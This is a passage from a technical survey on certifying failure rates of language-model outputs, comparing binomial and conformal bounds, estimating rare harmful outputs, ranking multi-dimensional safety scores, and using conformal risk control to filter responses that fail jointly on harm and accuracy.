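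The counterexample has only two calibration cases. With the chosen setting, the prediction set includes failure only if both cases fail. The conformal theorem then guarantees coverage of at least 90% in at least 1% of calibration sets. If the true failure rate is 20%, both cases fail in 4% of calibration sets, and the prediction set then contains every outcome and has 100% coverage. In the other 96%, it contains only "no failure" and covers 80% of new cases. The guarantee holds, but anyone who inferred that the failure rate was at most 10% would be wrong every time.

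The stronger conformal guarantee, which uses δ to limit the chance of an unlucky calibration set, has the same problem. It concerns the coverage of whatever set the procedure produces, so the procedure can meet it by producing uninformative sets often enough. Coppola and Mazo conclude that binomial intervals are the right tool for certifying a failure rate, though they leave open whether some other form of conformal prediction could do it.

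The two approaches are much more similar when scores are continuous. Suppose a team uses the largest of n independent calibration scores as its threshold. More than 1% of future scores will lie above it only if all n calibration scores fell below the top 1% of the distribution, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% at n = 299, the same number of cases as a binomial audit that finds no failures. The marginal conformal guarantee at α = 1% needs only 99 cases because it limits only the average share of future scores above the threshold, taken over calibration sets.

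Hulsman shows that this agreement holds whenever the loss is whether a prediction set misses the outcome. Choosing the threshold with an exact upper confidence bound then gives the same sets as split conformal prediction calibrated to give the stronger guarantee. A team that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold therefore needs as many labels with either method.

### When a conformal method is useful

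Conformal methods are more useful when the team has to choose a threshold. Suppose it blocks responses whose harm score is too high and wants to limit joint failures among those it releases. If it fixes the threshold in advance, it can count failures among the released responses and apply the binomial bound. If it tries 20 thresholds on the same labels and keeps one that passes, the bound is no longer valid. In the worst case, each threshold has a failure rate just above the limit and a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, at least one threshold would pass 64% of the time.

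Testing each threshold at δ/20 instead of δ can repair the counting method. For a 1% limit, this raises the number of clean released responses needed from 299 to 597. Another option is to use separate data. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) generates candidate prompts for a safety classifier on one part of the data, certifies and selects among them on another, and evaluates the result on a third. The classifier's risk is the share of malicious inputs it misses, so only malicious examples count towards n in the bound. Conformal rules instead use the ordering of the thresholds, so one calibration set can both choose the threshold and support the guarantee.

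The other use is prediction for individual prompts. In the example with 99 responses, the prediction is the same for a request for a pasta recipe as for a question about drug doses, and a failure rate doesn't distinguish between them either. To decide which prompts need a slower or more careful check, the team needs a quantity that varies with the prompt and a guarantee that predictions based on it are reliable.

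In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) define time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, as the number of responses a model generates for a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. Their method predicts a lower bound L on T for each new prompt. With a 90% target, T should be at least L for 90% of new prompts. If responses to a prompt are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the chance that T is at least L is (1−p)^(L−1). So if T has at least a 90% chance of being 100 or more for that prompt, p is at most about 0.1%.

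The main difficulty is that most prompts produce no unsafe response within the number of attempts the budget allows, so the team knows only that T is large. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt their methods. Before sampling, Davidov and colleagues decide at random whether to generate responses to each calibration prompt, with probabilities chosen to make good use of the budget. To correct for the skipped prompts, they weight the selected ones, so a prompt with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times if selected.

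In their main experiment, they used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, to generate about 30 million completions of the 99,442 sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. An automatic classifier called Detoxify labelled each completion as toxic or not. The optimized method stayed close to 90% coverage at every budget they tested, while a simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

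The theorem guarantees less than the 90% target because it subtracts a term for sampling error. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, δ = 5% and the best possible weights, that term is 3.2 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage is just under 87%. Each prompt gets its own bound, but the guarantee applies to the population of prompts. As Davidov and colleagues note, a team cannot select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% coverage holds for that group. The method also covers only one harm dimension, toxicity, and inherits any errors the classifier makes.

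### Estimating failures too rare to count

Even with a valid bound, counting takes many trials when the event is rare. An evaluator can instead test the parts of the event separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task. Suppose an evaluator starts an agent ten times at each of four milestones and it fails all 40 times. By the paper's formula, the probability that the agent passes all four in one uninterrupted attempt is at most about 0.006%, with 97.5% confidence. Forty failed attempts at the full task would give a much looser bound of 8.8%.

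The saving comes from multiplying the four probabilities. This requires the strong assumption that the chance of passing each milestone stays below its tested value whatever happened earlier in the attempt. There is no reason to expect this for harm dimensions, because hard prompts can make failures on different dimensions correlated, and the product of the separate rates would then be too low.

Repeated attempts weaken the result further. An attempt here means one try at one milestone, not a run through the whole task. In the same example, the evaluator can certify a completion probability of at most 1% for 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, the evaluator can use the same 40 results to certify that bound for only 10 attempts.

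Most other work on rare failures is aimed at sampling them more efficiently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first asked five models the same 313 harmful questions many times, without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but at least one of 10,000 random samples was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

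They used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 samples each time. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from this altered model. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, an answer with probability one in a million under the original model and one in 100 under the altered model would get a weight of 1/10,000. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate.

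The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 0.01% from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures and give a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%. But Angell and colleagues provide estimates, not confidence bounds. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original model produces, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

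Each estimate also applies to only one prompt, and a small change in wording can alter it greatly. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% after a paraphrase. Angell and colleagues then used estimates on 30% of 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This result is weak evidence about new kinds of prompt, because they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every original question would have had versions in both parts.

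In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the failure probability for one fixed prompt instead of an estimate, but they give no upper bound. They search the tree of possible responses word by word, following the branches that look most likely to become harmful. Whenever the text on a branch counts as harmful, they add that branch's exact probability to a running total. The true failure probability is at least this total, even if the search chooses its branches poorly.

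In one test on Phi-4 with a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. Its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to about 26%, which corresponds to only 12 full responses. The tree search proved that the probability was at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at the highest randomness setting. The largest lower bound in the tests on Llama 3.2 3B was about one in a million, for a question about robbing a bank. A lower bound can prove that a failure is possible but not that failures are rare. The bound also depends on the definition of harm, which in three of the tests was just the presence of certain words. Some responses that counted as harmful began with a warning and then named a general-purpose network tool.

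In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of a rare event over a population of prompts by breaking it into a series of more common events. They take the worst fraction of responses, search near the prompts that produced them to find worse ones, and repeat. If each of four steps keeps the worst 10%, the final event has an estimated probability of 0.01%. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They separately measured excessively long responses and, on the open-weight models, repetitive ones. Their prompts come from random numbers converted into tokens, so they caution against reading the results as failure rates in deployment.

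None of these methods has been applied to joint failures. Angell and colleagues also estimated rates of sycophancy and hallucination, but separately, so the results do not show how often the two occur together. Most of the methods need only a mark of 0 or 1 for each response, and the importance-sampling formula would stay the same if that mark recorded a joint failure. But it would be hard to alter the model to make the combination common, since a change that produces more harmful content may produce fewer refusals. The tree search assumes that a response stays a failure once it becomes one, which can be false for refusals because a model can begin by wrongly refusing a request and then answer it.

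## Turning a vector of safety scores into a ranking

Setting a conformal threshold requires ranking the score vectors, although counting joint failures does not. The team has to choose the ranking rule, and that choice determines which joint failure the guarantee covers.

### Why score vectors have no natural order

Suppose one response scores 60 for harmful content and 20 for false claims, while another scores 20 and 60. Each is worse on one dimension, so the scores alone do not determine which is worse overall. *Beyond Uncertainty Sets* (Ndiaye, 2025) describes this lack of a canonical order as a fundamental challenge for extending conformal prediction to vectors.

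The least controversial rule is the componentwise order, which ranks one response above another only if the first scores at least as high on every dimension. This rule leaves many pairs unranked. If the m scores are independent and have no ties, the probability that two random responses can be ranked is 2^(1−m), which is one half for two dimensions, one quarter for three and about 0.2% for ten.

A team could still build a region from this partial order. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) analyses a rule that accepts a new response if at least one calibration response is as bad or worse on every dimension. The rule rejects a new response exactly when it would join the Pareto frontier, the set of responses for which no other response is as bad or worse on every dimension. By exchangeability, the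 probability of rejection is the expected size of the frontier among all n+1 responses, divided by n+1.

With nine calibration responses and two scores, that probability is 10% if the scores always rise together, about 29% if they are independent, and 100% if one always falls as the other rises. The rule has no α to set, and its coverage depends on the distribution of the scores. Knowing the size of the observed frontier does not solve this problem, because Calafiore shows that the usual Beta law generally fails when conditioned on that size, and that correcting it requires knowing how the distribution of frontier sizes changes as the sample grows.

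### Any ranking fixed in advance restores the guarantee

We can rank the score vectors by choosing a function g that turns each one into a single number. Reordering the n+1 vectors reorders their numbers in the same way, so if the vectors are exchangeable, the numbers are too. The rank proof then applies to the numbers unchanged.

Any g chosen independently of the data gives the same coverage bounds as a single score, whatever the number of dimensions. Fan and Sesia (2025) state this result in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* and credit it to the 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer.

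A team may learn g from data, but not from the calibration set. In *Conformal Prediction for Ensembles*, Ochoa Rivera, Patel and Tewari (2024) measured the effect of breaking this rule. They collected the errors of four regression models into a vector, fitted a ranking to such vectors and aimed for 95% coverage. Average coverage on the five datasets in their main comparison ranged from 85.7% to 92.6% when they used the same calibration data for the ranking and the threshold, and from 92.6% to 96.1% when they reserved 20% of the calibration data for the ranking. Reusing the data makes the threshold too low, for the same reason that calibrating a grader on its own training examples does.

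### The ranking decides which failure the team bounds

Any fixed g gives valid coverage, but the choice of g determines what it means for a response to fall outside the region. Suppose all m scores are on a common scale, and a response fails on a dimension when its score on that dimension exceeds a cut-off t. The largest score exceeds t exactly when at least one score does, so ranking responses by their largest score bounds the probability that a response fails on at least one dimension. Bounds for other failure events follow from the same reasoning.

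| Number used for the ranking | Event that the threshold bounds |
|---|---|
| Largest score | Any-failure |
| k-th largest score | At-least-k failure |
| Smallest score | All-failure |
| Smaller of two named scores | That pair of failures, whatever happens elsewhere |
| min(H, max(R, C)), for scores H, R and C | Harmful content together with a wrongful refusal or a false claim |

As the last row shows, a team can write any combination of failures using "and" and "or", then replace each "and" with a minimum and each "or" with a maximum.

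The all-failure bound takes four steps.

1. Let Mᵢ be the smallest of the m scores of response i. Taking a minimum is a fixed function, so M₁, …, Mₙ₊₁ are exchangeable.

2. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and let t̂ be the k-th smallest of M₁, …, Mₙ. The rank proof gives P(Mₙ₊₁ ≤ t̂) ≥ 1−α.

3. Therefore P(Mₙ₊₁ > t̂) ≤ α.

4. The smallest score exceeds t̂ exactly when every score does. The probability that the new response exceeds t̂ on all m dimensions is therefore at most α.

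The proof requires no assumptions about how the scores depend on one another. Each Mᵢ is computed from the scores of one response, so the calibration set reflects how often high scores occur together.

As with a single score, the team chooses only α, and the data determine the cut-off t̂. If the team has already decided that any score above 50 is a failure, it should count all-failures and use a binomial bound instead.

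### An example with nine responses

Suppose graders score nine calibration responses from 0 to 100 for harmful content and false claims.

| Response | Harmful content | False claims | Larger score | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| 6 | 35 | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| 7 | 45 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
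| 8 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| 9 | 80 | 38 | 80 | 38 |

The componentwise order ranks only 22 of the 36 pairs. With α = 20%, (n+1)(1−α) = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold for any fixed ranking is the eighth smallest value.

The larger scores, sorted, are 12, 20, 30, 40, 45, 55, 65, 70 and 80. The eighth is 70, so the largest-score region contains the responses that score at most 70 on both dimensions. The smaller scores, sorted, are 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 25, 35, 38 and 60. The eighth is 38, so the smallest-score region contains the responses that score at most 38 on at least one dimension.

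The Bonferroni method gives each dimension its own threshold and divides α equally between them. Here each dimension gets 10%, and 10 × 0.9 = 9, so each threshold is the ninth-smallest calibration score on that dimension, which is the largest: 80 for harmful content and 70 for false claims. Each score exceeds its threshold with probability at most 10%, so the probability that at least one does is at most 20%.

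| | Largest-score region | Smallest-score region | Bonferroni rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses outside it | Either score above 70 | Both scores above 38 | Harm above 80 or false claims above 70 |
| Coverage, without ties | 80% | 80% | Between 80% and 90% |
| New response (50, 50) | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| New response (75, 20) | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| New response (90, 10) | Outside | Inside | Outside |

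In this example, the largest-score region lies inside the Bonferroni rectangle, so it gives a tighter limit on the same kind of event. The Bonferroni method sets its thresholds for the worst case, in which the two scores never exceed them in the same response. The rectangle's coverage is 81% if the scores are independent and 90% if they always rise together.

The smallest-score region accepts some responses that the other two regions reject and rejects some that they accept. It rejects a response that scores 50 on both dimensions and accepts one that scores 90 for harm and 10 for false claims. That is correct for a limit on all-failure, but a team worried about severe harm alone would need another limit. If the team reports both the largest-score and smallest-score regions, each guarantee holds separately, but up to 40% of new responses could fall outside at least one region.

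Averaging the two scores also gives a valid ranking. The eighth smallest average is 59, so the region would include a response that scored 100 for harm and 18 for false claims. An average lets a good score on one dimension offset a very bad score on another, which a safety limit should rarely allow.

If the team had instead fixed a limit of 50 on both dimensions before grading, only response 8 would count as an all-failure. One failure in nine gives a 95% upper bound of about 43% on the failure rate. The conformal statement looks much stronger only because it is a marginal guarantee about a cut-off computed from the data.

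### Putting scores on a common scale

Ranking by the largest or smallest score assumes that a score of 60 means something comparable on every dimension. Suppose the harm grader in the example had used a scale from 0 to 10, so that its scores were 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 8. The false-claims score would then be the larger of the two in every response, and the threshold would be 65. The region would still have 80% coverage, but it would not limit harm, because no harm score can exceed 10.

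Differences in spread cause a milder version of this problem. Fan and Sesia point out that the noisiest dimension can dominate the largest score and make the region needlessly wide in the other directions. The Bonferroni method never compares scores across dimensions, so changing the scale does not affect it. With the new harm scale, its thresholds would be 8 and 70.

A team can put the scores on a common scale without any data by deciding which scores are equally serious. If it considers a score of 40 for harm as bad as 80 for false claims, it can divide harm scores by 40 and false-claim scores by 80 before taking the largest or smallest. If it estimates the scales from data instead, it must preserve exchangeability, usually by using separate data for the estimates.

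Two recent methods estimate the scales without setting aside calibration cases for the purpose. They include the new response's unknown scores in the estimate, so that all n+1 responses are treated alike, and then work out which candidate scores fall inside the region. Fan and Sesia standardise each dimension by its mean and standard deviation. Rousseau and Messoudi (2026), in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, divide each score by a chosen quantile of the n+1 scores on that dimension and take the largest ratio. Adding one value can move that quantile only between two neighbouring calibration scores, which keeps the calculation manageable.

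### The sample cost of Bonferroni

The Bonferroni method gives finite thresholds only if α/m is at least 1/(n+1), so n must be at least m/α − 1. At α = 1%, that means 299 labelled responses for three dimensions and 999 for ten. Ranking by the largest score requires 99, whatever the number of dimensions. If the nine-response example had a third dimension, each dimension's share of α would be 6.7%, which is below 1/10, so all three Bonferroni thresholds would be infinite.

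*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) offers a more flexible way to set several thresholds on the same calibration data. In one version, the team chooses the thresholds that minimise a chosen function of them, such as their sum, while covering all the calibration cases except a limited number that it may discard. The method can also fit regions of other shapes, and it has a version with a high-confidence guarantee.

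This flexibility also requires more labels. With q thresholds, the team discards q cases in each of ⌊α(n+1)/q⌋ − 1 rounds. In the nine-response example, α(n+1)/q = 0.2 × 10/2 = 1, so the team cannot discard any responses. If the team minimizes the sum of the thresholds, the result is the smallest rectangle that contains all nine responses, which is the Bonferroni rectangle.

### Rankings that follow the dependence between scores

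Rectangles can be larger than necessary when scores are correlated, because they may include corners where responses almost never fall. Statisticians have developed several rankings that adapt to this dependence, mostly for regression, where the vector contains a model's prediction errors and the aim is a small region.

A copula describes how scores depend on one another after each is converted to its rank, from 0 to 1, within its own dimension. A team can use one to find a common level u such that all scores fall below their u-quantiles with probability 1−α. For two scores and α = 20%, u is 0.8 if the scores always rise together, √0.8 ≈ 0.894 if they are independent, and 0.9 in the worst case, which is the Bonferroni level. Knowing the dependence can therefore allow lower thresholds than Bonferroni.

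The weakness is that the team has to estimate the copula. Klein, Bethune and colleagues (2025) note in *Multivariate Conformal Prediction using Optimal Transport* that coverage can fall when the estimate differs from the true copula. According to Rousseau and Messoudi, an empirical copula guarantees coverage only as n goes to infinity, and a parametric copula also requires the chosen family to be correct. CopulaCPTS is an exception. In their comparison, Dheur and colleagues list it among the methods with finite-sample coverage.

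The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from a centre, adjusting for the spread of each score and the correlations between them. Ranking vectors by this distance gives an ellipsoidal region. If the centre and covariances come from separate data, the ranking is a fixed function and the finite-sample guarantee holds, even if the true distribution isn't elliptical. A poor fit only makes the region larger than necessary.

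**Density scores** use a model to estimate how common each score vector is, and rank the rarest vectors as the most extreme. The region then follows the shape of the data and can have several separate parts. This ranking also has finite-sample coverage if the density model is fitted on separate data, and errors in the estimated density again affect only the region's shape and size.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction* (Thurin, Nadjahi and Boyer, 2025) uses it to generalise the ranks 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 from single numbers to vectors.

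1. Split the calibration set into two parts of sizes n₁ and n₂.

2. Create n₁ reference vectors with lengths 1/n₁, 2/n₁, …, 1 and random directions. Match each score vector in the first part to one reference vector so that the sum of squared distances is as small as possible.

3. Extend this matching to a rank map R, which assigns a reference vector to any new score vector. The length of R(s) is the rank of s.

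4. Compute the ranks of the responses in the second part and use the ⌈(n₂+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.

Thurin and colleagues prove that, for exchangeable data, coverage is at least 1−α and at most 1−α + n_ties/(n₂+1), where n_ties is the largest number of responses that can share a rank. Ties occur because the map has only n₁ possible values. Computing the matching takes time proportional to n₁³ in general, although faster approximations exist.

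The split matters because a map built from the calibration vectors fits them exactly but fits new vectors only approximately. If the team accepted every vector with a rank of at most 0.8, coverage would approach 80% only in large samples. Klein and colleagues show that calibrating the threshold restores the finite-sample guarantee even when the map is a crude approximation. Ndiaye avoids the split by repeating the matching with each candidate vector included, and proves that the whole region can still be computed in time proportional to n³.

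Splitting a small calibration set can leave too few responses to set a finite threshold. If the team in the example used six of its nine responses to fit the map, only three would remain for the threshold. Since 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 rounds up to 4, which is more than the three scores available, the threshold would be infinite.

### Unusually safe responses

Safety scores have a good end and a bad end, so a ranking of score vectors should be one-sided, meaning that raising a score never makes a response rank as safer. Regression methods usually rank vectors by their distance from a centre instead, because a prediction error can be too high or too low. Rankings by the largest, smallest or k-th largest score are all one-sided, as is the Bonferroni rectangle.

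Ranking responses by distance from a centre can make a safer response count as more extreme than a less safe one. Suppose earlier data put the centre for the running example at (33, 38). A perfect response, with scores of (0, 0), is about 50 points from the centre, while response 8, with scores of (60, 65), is only about 38 points away. Coverage remains valid, but some responses fall outside the region because they are unusually safe.

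An ellipsoid centred at zero can still rank a failure on two metrics as less extreme than a failure on one. Suppose two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The squared Mahalanobis distance from zero is about 2.8 for the vector (1, 0) but only about 1.1 for (1, 1), because strongly correlated scores are often high together.

Density scores have a more general form of the same defect, because they rank rare responses as extreme whether they are very bad or very good. If a model often produced responses that were both harmful and false, a density ranking could place those responses well inside the region.

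Trying to make the region smaller can make the problem worse. In *Minimum Volume Optimal Transport for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) learn the distance used in the transport matching to minimise the region's volume, and they prove finite-sample coverage when the distance is learned from separate data. For safety scores, one way to reduce the volume is to exclude a sparsely populated corner of very safe responses. Their framework also allows a loss that penalises including some parts of the region more than others, but this alone does not make the ranking one-sided.

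Thurin and colleagues recognise that in classification, where low scores are also good, a centre-outward region would exclude the lowest values. They therefore replace the random directions with directions that have no negative components. Vectors near zero then tend to match short reference vectors and get low ranks. The coverage theorem still applies.

This variant is better suited to safety scores, but it does not guarantee a one-sided ranking. Suppose two responses have scores of (10, 10) and (60, 11), and the random reference vectors are close to (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The optimal matching sends the second response to (0.5, 0), because its high score is on the first dimension, and the first response to (0, 1). The second response then gets the lower rank, even though it is worse on both dimensions. A team can fix this by giving each vector the highest rank among all vectors that are no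 worse than it on any dimension, and then calibrating the threshold on these new ranks.

The method of Ochoa Rivera and colleagues takes many weighted sums of the scores, all with non-negative weights, and divides each sum by a limit estimated on separate data. It ranks responses by the largest of these ratios. The method is one-sided because raising a score cannot lower any of the sums and therefore cannot lower the rank. The weighted sums also let the region reflect dependence between the scores, for example by rejecting responses with moderately high scores on several dimensions.

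This region is always convex, which suits limits on any-failure but not on all-failure. The smallest-score region in the example is not convex, because it contains (90, 10) and (10, 90) but not (50, 50), which lies halfway between them.

Rousseau and Messoudi prove that their region is also one-sided, meaning that if it contains a vector, it contains every vector that is no higher on any dimension. *Multivariate Conformal Selection* (2025) uses a weaker condition, regional monotonicity, which requires every outcome inside a target region to score at least as high as every outcome outside it. The method computes conformal p-values from these scores and uses them to select cases, so a team could define the target region as a specific joint failure without ranking all the responses inside the region or all those outside it.

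| Ranking | Finite-sample coverage | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Largest, smallest or k-th largest score | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated copula, used directly | Only asymptotic | Yes, with upper thresholds |
| Ellipsoid or density | Yes, if fitted on separate data | No |
| Centre-outward transport ranks | Yes, with a split or the candidate included | No |
| Transport ranks with non-negative directions | Yes, with a split | Not always |
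| Largest of many weighted sums | Yes, with a split | Yes |
| Rousseau and Messoudi's scaling score | Yes, without a split | Yes |

### Coverage and region size in practice

Dheur and colleagues compared nine methods on 13 regression datasets, each with 7,207 to 50,000 cases and 2 to 16 outputs. All nine met the marginal coverage target, but they differed in region size, computing time and coverage for particular kinds of input.

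A density method had the smallest regions on average. The two methods that produce rectangles, one based on the largest score and the other on a copula, had larger regions. A method that places balls around samples from a generative model tended to have the largest. Rectangles were the fastest to compute, while methods that draw many samples typically took 100 to 200 times as long. Three of the more flexible methods had the best coverage for particular kinds of input, and the rectangle methods ranked in the middle.

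Klein and colleagues used a similar benchmark of 24 datasets to compare transport ranks with largest-score rectangles and with rankings by distance. Transport ranks gave smaller regions on most datasets with up to six outputs, but the advantage disappeared on those with 14 to 16. Thurin and colleagues' method gave smaller regions than rectangles and ellipsoids in a simulation, but they acknowledge that it can be more conservative than ellipsoids in multi-output regression.

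The newer rectangular methods narrow the gap. Fan and Sesia reported valid joint coverage and tighter intervals than existing methods on simulated and real data. Rousseau and Messoudi confirmed joint coverage on 29 real datasets. Their best version, a union of rectangles, had a competitive volume, and its advantage grew with the number of outputs. Lützow and colleagues tested ellipsoids and regions with several parts. Their method met the coverage target with less variation between calibration sets than methods that split the data, and in most settings its regions were similar in size or smaller.

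These results all come from regression or classification data, not safety scores. A small region is useful when it narrows down an unknown quantity such as a price or a location. For safety scores, the position of the upper boundary matters more than the volume, and shrinking the region by excluding very safe responses makes it worse. The published comparisons therefore give little reason to prefer a complicated ranking over ranking by the largest or smallest score.

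Safety scores also have many more ties than prediction errors, especially when the team ranks by the smallest score, because a zero on any dimension makes the smallest score zero. If 98% of responses have such a zero, the cut-off at α = 5% will almost always be zero. To get a cut-off that separates mild failures on all dimensions from severe ones, the team would have to set α below 2%, which requires at least 50 calibration responses and in practice many more.

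## Filtering outputs so that joint failures stay below a set rate

A team can reduce joint failures by adding a filter that blocks some of the model's responses before they reach the user. The filter's threshold determines how many failures get through. Conformal risk control sets that threshold so that the expected loss on a new case is at most α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as an extension of conformal prediction.

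### The rule for one threshold

Graders cannot label every new response before the user sees it, so the filter relies on a confidence score that software can compute immediately, such as the output of a safety classifier. A higher score means the response looks safer. The filter releases a response if the response's score is above a threshold λ, so raising λ makes the filter stricter. The team must finalize the classifier without using the calibration set.

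Suppose the team wants to limit responses that are both harmful and false. It has graders label n calibration responses and defines the loss of response i as

Lᵢ(λ) = 1 if its confidence is above λ and it fails on both harmful content and false claims, and 0 otherwise.

The rule picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n+1) ≤ α.

The sum counts the joint failures that the filter would have released from the calibration set. The extra 1 allows for the new response, whose loss is unknown but cannot exceed 1. If no value of λ meets the condition, the filter blocks everything.

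With n = 999 calibration responses and α = 0.5%, the condition is (released failures + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.005, so the filter may release at most four joint failures from the calibration set. With 1,000 responses, a raw failure rate of 0.5% would allow five, but the rule still allows only four. With fewer than 199 responses, the added 1 alone exceeds the limit, so the filter must block everything.

For a loss that is always 0 or 1, this is equivalent to split conformal prediction. Each joint failure's score is its confidence, and every other response gets the lowest possible score. The conformal threshold is the 995th smallest of the 999 scores, which is the fifth-highest confidence among the joint failures. The team can therefore grade responses in descending order of confidence and stop at the fifth joint failure.

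Conformal risk control also handles graded losses. If the team counted a mild joint failure as 0.2 and a severe one as 1, the same rule would limit the total severity of the released calibration responses to 4. In one test, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average share missed was 9.87%.

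### Where the proof uses monotonicity

The proof compares the chosen threshold with one that the team could compute only if it knew the new response's label.

1. Let λ′ be the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n+1 responses, including the new one, is at most α. Let λ̂ be the threshold that the rule picks from the n calibration responses.

2. At λ̂, the calibration losses plus 1 add up to at most α(n+1). The new response's loss is at most 1, so the average over all n+1 responses is also at most α. Since λ′ is the smallest threshold with this property, λ′ ≤ λ̂. If the filter blocks everything, λ̂ is the strictest setting and the inequality still holds.

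3. A stricter filter never releases a response that a more lenient one blocks, so each loss can only fall or stay the same as λ rises. The new response's loss at λ̂ is therefore no larger than its loss at λ′.

4. Reordering the n+1 responses does not change λ′. By exchangeability, the new response is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ equals the expected average loss at λ′, which is at most α. By step 3, its expected loss at λ̂ is at most α too.

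Only step 3 requires monotonicity, but without it the guarantee can fail completely. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to its maximum. This could happen if a filter had a huge number of settings and each released a different, unrelated set of failures. By luck, some setting would probably have no failures in the calibration set, and the rule could choose it even if it failed on most new responses.

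The joint loss is monotone because the filter only releases or blocks responses, without changing whether they are harmful or false. The same argument works for any-failure, at-least-k failure or any other combination, as long as a blocked response counts as zero loss. It may not work for a filter that rewrites responses, since a stricter setting could introduce a new error.

### What the budget guarantees and costs

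The guarantee is marginal, so the 0.5% limit holds on average over calibration sets. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's responses are both harmful and false, which is the highest possible rate given the separate failure rates in the running example. If responses are independent and confidence scores have no ties, about 44% of calibration sets produce a filter that releases joint failures on more than 0.5% of requests, and about 3% produce one that releases them on more than 1%. To be 95% confident that its own filter meets the 0.5% limit, the team could allow only one released joint failure in calibration instead of four.

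The guarantee holds however good or bad the confidence score is, but a better score lets the filter block fewer responses. A 2% rate means about 20 joint failures in the calibration set. A perfect score would rank them all at the bottom, and the filter would block 16 responses. If the score were unrelated to failure, the fifth joint failure from the top would typically appear about a quarter of the way down the list, so the filter would block about three-quarters of all responses.

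A team could also limit harmful responses alone. Any filter that releases at most four harmful calibration responses also releases at most four that are both harmful and false. With the same confidence score, the joint rule is therefore never stricter than the harm-only rule, and often more lenient. But it puts no limit on harmful responses that are accurate.

### Removing claims instead of whole responses

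The first filters with conformal guarantees covered only one dimension, factual accuracy. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 split each answer into claims, removed the low-confidence claims and merged the rest. An answer counted as a failure if any remaining claim was unsupported. They got their best confidence score by sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim.

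Mohri and Hashimoto annotated GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without an error from about 25% to about 80% and kept roughly half of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about 10% of the claims. The samples were small, and when Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly calibrated on half of the prompts and tested on the other half, measured factuality had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

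Stricter targets removed much more text. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring to medical questions with a 90% target and kept only 24% of claims on average. Learning a better combination of four scores raised the share kept to 39%.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improved the scores further with a method named MACI. Three language models each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and MACI takes a weighted average. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and keeps them in that order as long as the product of their probabilities stays above a calibrated threshold. If the estimates were accurate and errors were independent, this product would be the probability that every claim kept so far is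 true. The coverage guarantee holds without either condition, because calibration raises the threshold to correct for poor estimates.

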